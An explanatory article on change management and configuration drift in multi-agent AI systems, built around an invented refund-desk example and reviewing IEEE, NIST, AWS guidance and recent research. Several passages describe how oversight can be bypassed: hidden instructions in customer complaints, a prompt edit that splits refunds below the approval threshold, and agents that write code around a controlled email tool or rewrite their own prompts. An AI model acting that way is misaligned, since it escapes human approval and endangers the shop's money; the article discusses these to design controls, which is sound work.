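# Change management and configuration drift in deployed multi-agent AI systems

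## What can change in a multi-agent system, and what drift means

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that pass work to one another until they finish a task. Businesses use such systems to research questions, write software and deal with customers. A system's behavior depends on its program code, on each agent's written instructions, model, tools and permissions, and on the links between agents. People keep changing all of these long after the system goes live. Change management is the practice of recording, reviewing, testing, releasing and monitoring those changes. Configuration drift is a growing difference between the system that people tested and approved and the one that is running.

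### Agents, topology and policy

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, usually by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The model outputs a tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as a formula. At step $t$ the agent applies a decision function $\pi$ to its history so far to get an action, $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$. The environment returns an observation, $o_t = E(\alpha_t)$, and both are added to the history that the agent uses to choose its action at step $t+1$. An odd tool result at step two can therefore influence every later decision in the task.

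They describe a whole system by four parts, $S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$: a set of agents $A$, the environment $E$ the agents share, a communication topology $C$ and an orchestration policy $\Omega$. The system is multi-agent if $A$ has more than one member.

Topology means which agents exist, which of them can pass messages or work to which, and in what order. Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements. "Independent" agents report only to an aggregator. In a "centralized" system, workers communicate only with an orchestrator. "Decentralized" agents can all message one another, and a "hybrid" system has an orchestrator plus some direct links between workers. An orchestrator with four workers has four connected pairs in the centralized arrangement and ten if everyone can talk to everyone, so the choice also determines how many links somebody has to track. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, errors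 spread less where an orchestrator checked the work, so adding or removing a link can change behaviour even when every prompt stays the same.

An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits up a task and hands the parts to other agents. Kim and colleagues' $\Omega$ covers how it combines the workers' outputs, whether it can override a worker, whether memory persists between rounds, and when to stop. That is too narrow for change control, because an engineer could leave all four settings alone and still make the system dangerous by raising a spending limit. So from here on, "policy" means all the rules that govern what agents may do: prompts (their standing written instructions), permissions, spending limits and the conditions for asking a human.

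Official definitions have changed in the same way. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools. It also allows for larger systems with sub-agents and software that orchestrates them. It advises operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, which makes the topology a security setting as well as a design choice.

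### A refund desk

Take an invented online shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a day and handles them with five agents.

- The orchestrator receives each request, hands parts of it to four workers and decides the outcome.
- Intake reads the customer's message and extracts the order, the amount and the reason.
- Policy lookup finds the passage in the shop's refund terms that applies.
- Fraud check compares the claim with the customer's history and rates the risk.
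- Payment sends the money.

The topology is centralized, meaning workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator. A human must approve every refund above $200 before the payment agent can issue it, which makes this step an approval point. A monitor, a separate language model with its own prompt, reads the transcripts (the full record of messages and tool calls) and flags suspicious cases for staff.

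Staff could change almost any of this in an afternoon without touching the program code. They could reword a prompt, switch the fraud check to a cheaper model, edit the refund terms, or move the $200 approval threshold. An edit to one part of the system can change how other parts behave. For example, someone might improve the intake prompt by telling the agent to list each returned item separately, and the orchestrator might then treat each item as its own refund. A $350 order would go through as two refunds of $175, both below the threshold, so the human would never see it. The approval rule would be unchanged, and a reviewer who looked only at the intake prompt would probably have called the edit harmless.

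### The four activities of configuration management

Long before there were AI agents, engineers developed configuration management to keep track of many changing parts. IEEE Standard 828 (IEEE, 1998) divides the work into four functions: configuration identification, configuration control, status accounting, and audits and reviews.

Identification means deciding which parts to control, called configuration items, and giving each item and each version of it a unique name. IEEE includes specifications, databases and test plans alongside the code, as well as the compilers and test beds that developers use. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011, updated 2019) adds the idea of a baseline, a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on and may change only through change control. In a multi-agent system, the baseline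 is the recorded set of items that people tested and approved together. NIST also counts the way components connect as part of a system's configuration, so the topology of the refund desk belongs in its baseline under the older definition.

In configuration control, someone documents the need for a change, someone analyses what it would affect, and a named authority approves or rejects it. Only after approval does anyone verify, implement and release the change. A request must state at least the items and versions concerned, who is asking and when, how urgent the change is, why it is necessary and what it consists of. The authority is called the configuration control board, though IEEE allows the board to be one person.

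Status accounting means keeping a record of each item. IEEE asks for the first approved version, the status of requested changes, and the progress of approved changes. If a customer of the refund desk disputes a decision, staff can use this record to find which fraud-check prompt was live at the time. An audit checks the actual item against what it should be, and IEEE requires at least one audit before release.

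IEEE (1990) replaced a 1983 edition of the standard, and the 1998 edition replaced IEEE (1990). The early editions covered the contents of a written plan, and IEEE (2012) extended the standard to the activities themselves. IEEE made the 2012 edition inactive in March 2023 because it had gone ten years without revision, and has since authorised a project to revise it.

NIST credits IEEE 828 as an influence but divides the work into four phases: planning, identifying and implementing configurations, controlling changes, and monitoring. Monitoring is the useful addition, because IEEE's minimum audit comes before release. NIST warns that setting up a secure configuration and controlling changes to it are usually not enough to keep a system secure. Someone also has to check the live system for unauthorised changes and undocumented components, preferably with automated tools that show where it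 departs from the approved baseline.

Teams that run servers and networks routinely make this comparison. They declare the state they want in files under version control, specifying details such as which version of a program to run, how many copies, and which network ports to open. A tool reads the real state from the machines and computes the difference. Terraform, which sets up cloud resources from such files, shows the operator its planned changes before making them. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, repeats the comparison continuously and corrects any differences. Where a person reviews the difference, they can either restore the declared state or accept the change and update the file.

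The method works only if the files describe everything that matters and a tool can read the running state. Both conditions can be met for a prompt or a permission, but there is little official guidance so far for the rest of a multi-agent system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* is a project to adapt the US government's catalogue of security controls to AI, which federal agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026. It proposes a set of controls for multi-agent systems, but the project page listed no draft of them as of 20 October 2026.

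### Configuration drift and behavioural drift

Comparing files with the running system finds configuration drift but not behavioural drift, which is a change over time in what the system does, whether or not any recorded configuration item has changed. Either kind of drift can occur without the other.

While tracing a fault, an engineer at the refund desk gives the intake agent permission to call the payment tool, then forgets to remove it. Intake has no instructions to pay anyone, so it never uses the tool, and the next day's 10,000 decisions are the same as they would have been without the change. This is configuration drift without behavioural drift. It still matters a good deal because intake reads whatever strangers write, and a customer who hides instructions in a complaint now has a route to the shop's money that the approved system did not contain. Comparing intake's permissions with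 the approved ones would reveal the change in seconds, but no study of refund outcomes would.

A system's results can change even when every item stays exactly as approved. For example, customers might start using chatbots over the winter to write their complaints, making the letters longer, more fluent and better informed about consumer law. Intake then classifies more of them as "faulty goods", policy lookup returns the more generous clause, and the share of approved requests rises from 70 to 78 percent. That is 800 more refunds a day, yet a comparison with the baseline shows no difference. A bad batch of kettles could produce the same rise, in which case the extra approvals would be correct, so somebody has to read cases to find out whether anything has gone wrong.

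Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, draws the same line, setting configuration drift, a familiar problem of ordinary software, against decision patterns that move away from the design "without explicit parameter changes". Rath's example has a different cause: over hundreds of interactions, a routing agent comes to favour some of its sub-agents over others. The figures in *Agent Drift* come from simulated workflows, so they support the distinction and leave open how common such drift is in live systems. (Rath also uses "behavioral drift" in a narrower sense, for agents that develop new strategies.)

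Configuration drift is harder to distinguish from a change in behaviour when an outside supplier is involved. If a model provider alters a model without changing its name, the operator's records still match even though the running model is no longer the one people tested. This is configuration drift by definition, but the operator will probably notice it first as a change in behaviour.

### Why agents are harder to manage than ordinary software

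Most conventional programs return the same output for the same input, so if a test passes before an edit and fails after it, the edit probably caused the failure. With agents, the same pattern is much weaker evidence, because results can vary even when nothing has changed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran professional tasks five times under identical settings with five agent configurations, excluding runs that failed because of infrastructure problems. Between 18 and 46 percent of tasks did not get the same result (pass, partial or fail) every time. The actions agents take also vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents answering the same question ten times took between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, and inconsistency predicted failure. The paper concludes that tests that check for an exact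 output are "flaky by design".

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of repeated runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when the runs split evenly. A refund agent that gave the right answer in three attempts out of five would score 0.04. One that always gave the wrong answer would score 1, because the measure captures only repeatability. The problem persists in better models. Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability alongside much larger gains in capability, and the variation that Sediqin and colleagues measured dates from October 2026.

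The wording of instructions can also change. No tool rejects an ambiguous sentence in a prompt the way a compiler rejects malformed code, and two wordings that a reviewer would call equivalent may lead to different actions. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency across wordings as a separate measure of reliability, and test whether an agent handles "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" equally well. In a multi-agent system, the agents also reword instructions for one another. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes a coding agent whose limit, "do not delete outside auth", becomes "clean up irrelevant files" as it passes through memory, and read-only access that widens into permission to edit live settings. The paper calls this "constraint drift", a third use of the word. It can happen within a single task, even when the approved prompt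 file has not changed. At the refund desk, "refund opened software only if our technicians confirm a fault" could reach the payment agent as "faulty software, refund".

Some systems also create parts of themselves as they run. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent delegates searches to subagents working in parallel. If the lead agent writes a subagent's instructions at run time, those instructions were never in any baseline and may be gone before an auditor looks. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) points out that classical configuration management does not explicitly address elements created at run time. Suppose the refund orchestrator starts a temporary agent to translate a complaint from Portuguese. For a minute and a half, the system has six agents instead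 of five, and a link that nobody approved individually. A reviewer can still approve the rule that sets how many agents the orchestrator may start and with what permissions.

A change may also arrive while work is under way. Ge and colleagues report that Claude Research ran long tasks that carried their state with them, so a software update could catch agents halfway through. The team kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic across gradually. The refund desk receives ten thousand requests a day, or about seven a minute. If each takes six minutes, some 40 are open at any moment, besides the larger refunds that wait overnight for a human. Suppose the fraud check rates the risk of a $900 refund one evening, an engineer replaces the payment agent's prompt at eight the next morning, and the approver agrees to the refund at nine, relying on the earlier rating. The old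 fraud check and the new payment prompt have then handled the same case, though nobody tested them together.

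## Listing the parts and fixing an approved baseline

To find out which versions handled that $900 refund, the shop needs a list of its parts, a permanent identifier for every version of each part, and a record of which versions people approved as a set.

### What belongs on the list

A list of the five agents would leave out most of what can change. Agentic Configuration Management (ACM), the scheme that Quessadda-Vial published in August 2026, includes a test for what counts as a configuration item. A part qualifies if it belongs to the system's declared structure, affects how the system runs, carries rules, permissions, evidence or deployment details, or needs a version history so that people can reproduce or audit a result. Any one of these is enough. At the refund desk, the test produces a list like this:

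- The prompts of all five agents and of the monitor.
- The models, with their exact version names and sampling settings. Sampling settings control how a model picks each next word. A higher "temperature", for example, makes the choice more random.
- The tools and their descriptions. A model decides which tool to call by reading the descriptions, so rewording one can change what an agent does even though the tool's code stays the same.
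- Documents that agents consult, such as the refund terms.
- Permissions and spending limits.
- Memory stores, where agents keep notes between cases.
- The links between agents.
- Approval points, including what the approver sees on the screen.
- Monitors, including how suspicious a case must look before they alert staff.

Agent memory is hard to include in an approved baseline because its contents change with every case, so nobody can approve them in advance. The organization can still approve which agents may write to memory and how long notes stay there.

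Each item also needs some facts recorded with it. In the operating guidance for agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), *AGENTOPS02-BP01 Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations* recommends recording every prompt's purpose, the agent that uses it, its expected behaviour, its evaluation criteria, and its owner. The expected behaviour is easy to skip but probably the most useful to a reviewer. If the entry for policy lookup reads "quotes the relevant clause word for word", someone who later shortens the agent's answers can see that other parts of the system may rely on the quotation.

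### Fixing the versions and tying them together

Somebody can edit version 17 of a file without changing the version number. The usual way to detect such an edit is with a digest, a short string that software computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character digest for a file of any length, and changing a single comma produces a different digest. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, applies this to agent definitions. A "lockfile" lists the approved digests, and the installer checks each definition against them. Madatha presents the lockfile as a way to catch accidental or automated corruption, so protecting against an insider who can rewrite both the definition and the lockfile requires other controls.

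ACM calls each fixed version of an item a revision. Each revision has a digest, its own identifier and the lasting name of the item it belongs to. Editing an item creates a new revision and leaves the old one intact. Revisions move in one direction only, from draft through validated, approved, released and deprecated to archived, so nobody can return a released prompt to draft, change it and release it again under the same identifier.

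Some items have no file that the operator can hash. For a model on a provider's servers, the operator has to record the provider's version name and trust it. If an outside tool comes without versioned definitions, the operator can save a copy of the tool's description and hash that.

A baseline is a fixed list of exact revisions, with entries such as "policy lookup prompt, revision 17" and never "the current policy lookup prompt". AWS advises teams to keep prompts in a central store and have agents refer to them by ID, so that a prompt edit does not require a new release of the program. This is sensible, but the reference has to include the revision. If the ID leads to whichever revision is newest, the live system can change as soon as someone publishes an edit.

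AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* adds that a team must explicitly designate a baseline as known to be good. The previous version does not qualify automatically, because it may have gone live only an hour ago. AWS tells teams to designate a known-good configuration for each agent, whereas ACM's baseline covers the whole system. Per-agent baselines are not enough for a multi-agent system, because two agents may each have a good record with older partners but never have worked together.

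A manifest is the written form of a baseline. Here is a short one for the refund desk, in which only the policy lookup agent's prompt has its own row. A full version would also list the other agents' prompts separately and add the digests, the approver's name and the test results.

| Item | Revision | Contents | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 4 | Provider's version name; temperature 0.2 | – |
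| Refund terms | 12 | The text that policy lookup searches | – |
| Policy lookup prompt | 17 | "Quote the clause that applies" | – |
| Payment permission | 3 | Payment agent only; original card only | – |
| Intake agent | 14 | Reads the customer's message; no tools | Main model |
| Policy lookup agent | 22 | May search the refund terms | Its prompt, main model, refund terms, intake |
| Fraud check agent | 9 | May read customer history | Main model, intake |
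| Orchestrator | 31 | Exchanges messages with all four workers | Main model, intake, policy lookup, fraud check |
| Approval point | 5 | Stops refunds above $200; shows the approver the clause and the risk rating | Orchestrator |
| Payment agent | 8 | May call the payment tool | Main model, orchestrator, approval point, payment permission |
| Monitor | 6 | Own model and prompt; compares decisions with the quoted clause | All five agents |

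ACM stores this configuration separately from the record of any run. It uses four linked graphs: one for the approved items and their dependencies, one for revision history, one for policies and evidence, and one for what happened during execution. Each agent or task in the execution graph points to the exact revision that produced it. For the $900 refund, the risk rating would point to the evening's baseline and the payment to the morning's, so an investigator could see from these links that the refund used an untested mixture of the two.

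Runs can add to the execution graph but can never alter the approved items. Without this rule, every case the agents handled could change what people had approved. ACM can rebuild the state of a past run by applying its logged events in order to the baseline. This replay does not rerun the language models, which might well give different answers the second time.

### How a change spreads

Suppose the orchestrator sometimes misreads long clauses. An engineer writes revision 18 of the policy lookup prompt, which tells the agent to answer "entitled" or "not entitled" with a one-line reason. Policy lookup now performs better when tested alone.

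To find what else needs checking, ACM gives every item one of three impact values, in rising order: none, local and propagated. The edited prompt starts at local and everything else at none. The software then recalculates all the values in rounds:

$$\iota_{k+1}(v) = \iota_0(v) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{u \to v} \tau_{uv}\big(\iota_k(u)\big)$$

Here $\iota_k(v)$ is the impact on item $v$ after $k$ rounds, and the arrow $u \to v$ means that $v$ depends on $u$. The function $\tau_{uv}$ determines how much impact the link passes on, and $\sqcup$ selects the highest value. An item therefore keeps its starting value unless something it depends on passes it a higher one. The process stops when a round changes nothing. For the new prompt it goes like this:

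1. The policy lookup agent changes to propagated, because it uses the prompt.
2. The orchestrator follows, because it decides cases from policy lookup's answers, and so does the monitor, which reads them.
3. The approval point and the payment agent follow, because both depend on the orchestrator.
4. Nothing changes, and the process ends.

Five of the other ten items need rechecking. Quessadda-Vial stresses that people should evaluate the listed items again before trusting them, not assume they have failed. Two of the five do have problems. The approver's screen no longer shows the relevant clause, only the agent's verdict, so the approver has to judge a $900 refund without seeing the rule behind it. The monitor has nothing to compare decisions with. A check that stopped at direct dependents would have reached the policy lookup agent and missed both problems.

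The process always ends, even if dependencies form a loop, because an item's impact value can only rise, and can do so at most twice. Quessadda-Vial proves this and also shows that the result does not depend on the order in which the software visits the items.

Loops cause a different problem at the refund desk. The manifest leaves out that the orchestrator also writes the requests the workers receive. If it included those links, tracing a change to policy lookup would lead to the orchestrator, then to intake and the fraud check, and so to every agent. Staff would be told to recheck everything after nearly any edit.

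ACM deals with this by giving each type of link a policy. A "blocking" link passes the impact on and may keep the dependent item out of use until someone reassesses it. A "warning" link passes the impact on for attention. Links marked "informational" or "none" pass on nothing. If the orchestrator forwards the customer's message to intake unaltered, the shop could reasonably mark that link informational. But all links of one type must share a policy, so the shop would first have to define "forwards text unchanged" as a separate type from "writes instructions". If someone misjudges this, items disappear from the recheck list without warning. Under ACM, each operator also decides what combination of impact, test results and evidence allows an item to go live.

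### What the evaluation showed

Quessadda-Vial tested a Python version of ACM on LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three frameworks for building agent systems. For each framework, an adapter translated the system's own description into ACM's items and links. All three frameworks produced the expected outcomes in 27 scenarios, such as an attempt to edit a released baseline. Three of the scenarios, which involved changes made during a run and a drifted prompt, passed with documented departures from the original plan. In each of these three, a layer outside the core engine supplied part of the result.

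Nine further cases measured how far changes spread in a configuration of 11 items and 13 links. A local change, such as an edited prompt, affected two other items, and a change to the shared model affected five. The numbers were identical across the frameworks and over five repetitions, as expected, because the translated systems were designed to have equivalent dependencies.

The most informative test used a separate configuration of 13 items and 18 links, again with a change to a shared model. Checking only direct dependents found six of the nine affected items and missed three workflows. ACM and an exhaustive manual search both found all nine, but the manual search took ten inspections and ACM took one query. With ACM, nobody has to search that carefully every time. This advantage would presumably grow with the size of the system, though the evaluation did not include a large one.

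In these tests, "affected" means "reachable through declared links". None of the experiments changed a prompt and then measured whether downstream agents behaved differently, so they give no evidence of how well the links predict real regressions. The expected answers came from the same study as the scheme, and nobody outside it checked them. The tests also left out live business systems, MCP connections and long-term memory. Such limits are common in the field. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents and found many controlled evaluations but much less evidence from sustained operation.

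The links may also be wrong. CrewAI works out part of its workflow only while running, so the adapter could not read all the links in advance and relied partly on information people supplied. If they forget a link, ACM will produce a neat but incomplete list.

### Comparing versions by authority

ACM's recheck list does not rank changes by how much harm they would allow. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a record built around what each agent has permission to do. The name refers to a software bill of materials, a list of the packages inside a program that companies use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. That list might show that an agent includes a web browser library, but not whether the agent is allowed to send an email without approval.

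AgentRiskBOM adds the missing fields, which cover each agent's owner, model, tools, credentials, memory, level of autonomy, approval rules, emergency stop and logs, and whether it can delegate work or share memory with other agents. It stores digests of prompts, so a company can share the record without revealing the text. People can also mark a field "unknown".

Dutta and Moharir filled in these records for 13 open-source agents and then introduced 33 changes, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval or switching off logging. The comparison software found all 33 and labelled each correctly, roughly as expected when software compares structured fields. Dutta and Moharir describe the result as detecting changes that the record represents, not as discovering vulnerabilities. The result does show that the check is easy to automate once the fields exist.

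Their risk scores are less reliable. Two scoring formulas ranked the agents in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46 percent of the time. A team could use the scores to decide what to review first, but should not use a score cutoff to approve releases.

Suppose the refund desk's next proposed baseline contains two edits. The difference report might look like this:

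| Item | Change | Effect on authority |
|---|---|---|
| Payment permission, 3 → 4 | Allowed destination: "original card" becomes "any account" | **Wider** |
| Intake agent, 14 → 15 | 50 lines of prompt rewritten | None |

An ordinary text comparison would show 51 changed lines, and a reviewer would probably spend nearly all their time on the prompt. Under the old permission, the payment software rejects any refund destination except the card that paid for the goods, whatever the agents request, so someone who fools the agents can at most get an undeserved refund to that card. Under the new permission, a stranger who writes in about somebody else's order could have the money sent to their own bank account, which no rewording of the intake prompt could have made possible under the old permission.

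The prompt still needs testing. The earlier intake edit that split a $350 order into two refunds bypassed the human approver without changing any permissions, and AgentRiskBOM would have recorded only a new prompt digest. A report should never label a change "low risk" just because it leaves authority unchanged.

The record also doesn't enforce anything. If it lists "original card only" but the payment software accepts any account, the agents can pay any account. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that AgentRiskBOM depends on accurate declarations and does not by itself prevent attacks. It is meant to inform the person who decides on a release. To enforce the limit, the payment software has to check the destination, and the release process has to reject wider permissions that no named person has approved. Generating the record directly from the payment software's settings also helps, because a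 record typed by hand can be wrong from the first day.

### Agents that exist for a minute

All of this assumes that an item exists before anyone approves it, but the temporary agent that translates a Portuguese complaint does not exist in advance. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that if a person must register every agent beforehand, staff will either skip registration or run agents where the control doesn't apply to avoid the delay. Instead, people can approve a template with limits in advance.

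*Cutscene Agent* (2026) describes a system that produces animated scenes. A "director" agent can create a sub-agent by writing its instructions and listing the tools it may use. Ordinary software enforces that list and a limit on the number of turns. This enforcement is useful, but the director still chooses the list. Unless a person has limited which tools the director may grant, a director that makes a mistake or is manipulated can give a sub-agent tools it shouldn't have.

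A template for the refund desk's translator could therefore read:

- **Task:** translate one customer's message.
- **Model:** main model, revision 4.
- **Instructions:** fixed text; the orchestrator fills in only the language and the message.
- **Tools:** none.
- **Limits:** ten turns, two translators at once, no power to create other agents.
- **Record:** the template revision, the full instructions, and the agent that created it.

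The template is a configuration item like any other and belongs in the baseline. The individual translators belong in the record of the run.

The defaults of agent frameworks should be checked carefully. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, by default allows sub-agents to nest three levels deep and five to run at once, and each inherits its parent's tools. Inheritance would be harmless for a translator created by the refund orchestrator, which cannot send money, but a helper created by the payment agent could send money. Limits can also multiply across levels. If a template allowed five sub-agents per parent and three levels, one agent could have 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants, so a template should also cap the total.

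Tool lists can vary even between agents from the same template. *Holos* (2026) describes a system that assembles agents on demand from stored profiles and can draw on a repository of more than 8,000 tool servers. The system adds randomness to tool selection so that similar agents do not all get the same tools. Its operator would have to approve the pool of tools in advance and record which ones each agent received. Templates can also limit access to data. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of cyber-defence agents, the manifest caps the number of queries per investigation and records per query.

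An agent that can run code may get around its tool list. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a small function to send emails directly, bypassing the email tool that the company controls. Such agents may also rewrite their own prompts or create tools that outlast the task. The template for these agents has to restrict their environment, for instance by blocking network access and making the prompt files read-only.

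ACM's evaluation included four scenarios of this kind. The software accepted a temporary agent that matched its template, rejected one that sought extra permissions, detected a forbidden change to an agent's behaviour, and handled the promotion of a temporary agent to a permanent item. If the orchestrator creates the translator forty times a day, the translator is effectively a sixth agent, and the shop should promote it so that it is listed and tested like the other five. Until then, the template limits the damage a bad translation can do but doesn't ensure that the translation is good.

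### From hand edits to controlled versions

AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* describes five levels of maturity. At level 1, prompts sit inside program code or staff maintain them by hand in each environment. Changes go live without evaluation, and no one keeps a history of them. If the refund desk worked this way, an engineer could edit the policy lookup prompt on a Friday and nobody could recover the old wording on Monday.

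At level 2, the team keeps prompts in a versioned store and colleagues review changes, but restoring an old version is still manual. Software first enforces the process at level 3, where a prompt cannot become active without approval and a passing evaluation, and logs record who changed what. Level 4 adds gradual releases and automatic correction of drift. At level 5, the team can trace any change in its quality measures to a specific version and restore an earlier baseline within minutes.

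Public code suggests that many teams are near the bottom. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a study of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. About 10 percent were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and three quarters of the matching pairs were between different organisations, so people are copying instructions from strangers without recording where they came from. About 58 percent of the files had never changed since they were first saved, and fewer than 1 percent declared any limits on permissions. These last two figures are weaker evidence because some files were new and the permissions search was unreliable. Most of the files also instruct coding assistants, which may differ from agents that handle customers' money.

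The AWS levels are one supplier's advice, and most of them name AWS products as the way to comply, but they are still a fair checklist for a single agent. For a system of several agents, like the refund desk, they lack a baseline that covers the whole system and a way to trace a change to the parts that depend on it. The shop could satisfy level 3 for all five agents, with every prompt versioned, reviewed and tested, and still release the new policy lookup prompt without noticing that the clause no longer appeared on the approver's screen.

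## Deciding how much review a change needs

Software can list every difference between a proposed baseline and the approved one, but someone still has to decide who reviews the differences and how closely. It makes more sense to sort the changes by what they can affect than to send them all to one committee, which would waste its time on spelling corrections.

### Five tiers of change

The scheme below sorts changes into five tiers, from edits to wording up to changes to the controls on the system. It is a suggested starting point, not an industry standard, and a company with different risks might divide the tiers differently.

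| Tier | Example at the refund desk | Who reviews | Evidence required | What may pass automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wording | Intake asks for the order number more politely | A colleague who did not write it | Standard tests on past cases | Edits that pass the tests, except to the orchestrator's prompt |
| 2. Capability | The fraud check moves to a cheaper model | The agent's owner and the owners of agents that use its output | Repeated runs of the old and new versions on the same cases | Nothing |
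| 3. Authority | The payment agent may send money to any account | The manager who answers for the money, and a security reviewer | The reason, the largest possible loss, and a test showing that the payment software refuses anything beyond the new limit | Narrower permissions that pass the tests |
| 4. Topology | The fraud check may message intake directly | The owner of the whole system | An updated map of the links, and whole-system runs that include a deliberate error in one agent | Temporary agents that fit an approved template |
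| 5. Approval points and monitors | The approval threshold rises from $200 to $400 | Someone outside the team that wants the change, and a person who does the approving | Cases that must stop still stop, and planted bad cases still raise alerts | Nothing |

To place a change in a tier:

1. Use software to list every item that differs from the approved baseline. The author's description helps to explain the change but may leave something out.
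2. Give each item a tier, and choose the higher one if two fit. A tool that only looks up delivery dates adds a capability, but a tool that can cancel orders also adds authority.
3. Run the proposed baseline on a fixed set of past cases. Compare which cases stop for a human, what the approver sees and which cases the monitor flags. If any of these changes, move the release to tier 5.
4. Send the whole release to the reviewers for its highest tier, or split it so that the spelling correction does not have to wait.
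5. Record the tier, the evidence and the name of whoever approved the release.

Without step 3, the intake edit that split a $350 order into two refunds of $175 would be classified as a wording change. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 past requests, 60 of them above $200. The approved baseline holds all 60 for a human, but the new prompt holds only 51 because it splits nine orders with several items into smaller refunds that go through. The edit moves to tier 5, and so would the policy lookup prompt that changed the approver's screen. The comparison can only find problems that the test requests trigger, so it would miss the splitting if none of the 1,000 customers had returned several items at once.

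The recheck list from Agentic Configuration Management is better for deciding what to test than for deciding how much review a change needs. Most changes at the refund desk reach the approval point through the orchestrator, so if a change moved to tier 5 whenever the list included an approval point, nearly every edit would end up there.

In an emergency, the engineer on call should be able to stop an agent or narrow a permission immediately and have the change reviewed afterwards. Nobody should use this exception to widen a permission or raise the approval threshold, however urgent the change seems.

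### Adding the business question

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends a matrix that classifies changes by technical scope and business impact. Technical scope is whether the change is to a prompt, tool, model or architecture. Business impact ranges from none, through minor adjustment and significant process change, to an effect on legal compliance. Together, they determine who approves the change, how much documentation it needs and how rigorous its testing must be. For example, a prompt tweak with no business impact goes through quickly, while a new tool with compliance implications gets the full review. AWS gives only these two examples, so each operator has to decide how to review the other combinations.

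AWS's technical categories don't include permissions or monitors, so a change from "original card" to "any account" has no obvious place in the matrix. Somebody also has to judge the business impact, and whoever made the intake edit could honestly have written "none".

But the matrix considers how a change affects the business, which the five tiers miss. Suppose the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14. This edits a couple of characters in the refund terms and changes no permissions, yet thousands of customers will no longer get their money back, and consumer law may forbid the shorter window. The simplest fix is to replace AWS's technical categories with the tiers and keep its question about business impact. A significant process change then adds the manager of that process to the reviewers, and a change that affects compliance adds a lawyer, whatever the tier.

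AWS also suggests a periodic review, for example every quarter, to check that agents still match the company's current rules. The rules can change while the agents stay the same, and reviewing change requests would not reveal the mismatch.

### Why a new link can matter

Topology ranks above authority because a link can pass on authority indirectly and links determine where mistakes spread. Letting the intake agent message the payment agent could be almost as risky as giving intake the payment tool, even though the new link grants no permission and may take only one line in a file.

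Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark (a set of test tasks) and an architecture. They used nine models from three companies, six benchmarks and five architectures (single-agent, independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid). They kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same so that differences in results would come from the architecture or the model. They report that independent agents amplify "trace-level" errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized systems, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones.

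The 17.2 figure for independent agents estimates how much extra computational work arises when coordination between agents fails, not how many more wrong answers they give. Kim and colleagues derive the measure from the tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the record of each run, set a single agent at 1.0, and apply one value per architecture to every model and benchmark. Independent systems failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents. Single agents succeeded at 46.6 percent of tasks, centralized systems at 46.3 percent and independent ones at 37.0 percent. The 17.2 is also hard to interpret, because independent agents never communicate, and the paper's breakdown of errors lists no coordination failures for them.

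The same paper includes a statistical model for predicting success, but its fit is modest. Its cross-validated $R^2$, the share of variation it explained in configurations left out of the fitting, was 0.373. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the other sixteen parameters, including all the measures of coordination, added about one percentage point. Error amplification had no statistically detectable effect of its own ($p = 0.66$). The statistical model was better at ranking architectures: it picked the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 54 percent for a version that used only the language models' capability.

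The raw success rates are a sounder reason to review topology changes carefully. On a financial analysis benchmark, centralized systems succeeded 80.8 percent more often than a single agent. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, independent agents succeeded 70 percent less often than a single agent. The average effect of using several agents was close to zero across all the benchmarks. An engineer who changes how the agents are connected can't safely assume whether the change will help or hurt, and has to test it on the system's own work.

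Even the order in which agents run can matter. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four agents with fixed prompts judged invented credit applications one after another, in all 24 possible orders. With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67 percent to above 95 percent depending only on the order. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. The rate also varied with larger models, by at least 14 percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives wider ranges elsewhere for both sizes, and all the models are older ones. At the refund desk, an engineer might move the fraud check ahead of policy lookup to save time, and a reviewer who compared only the prompts would not see the change.

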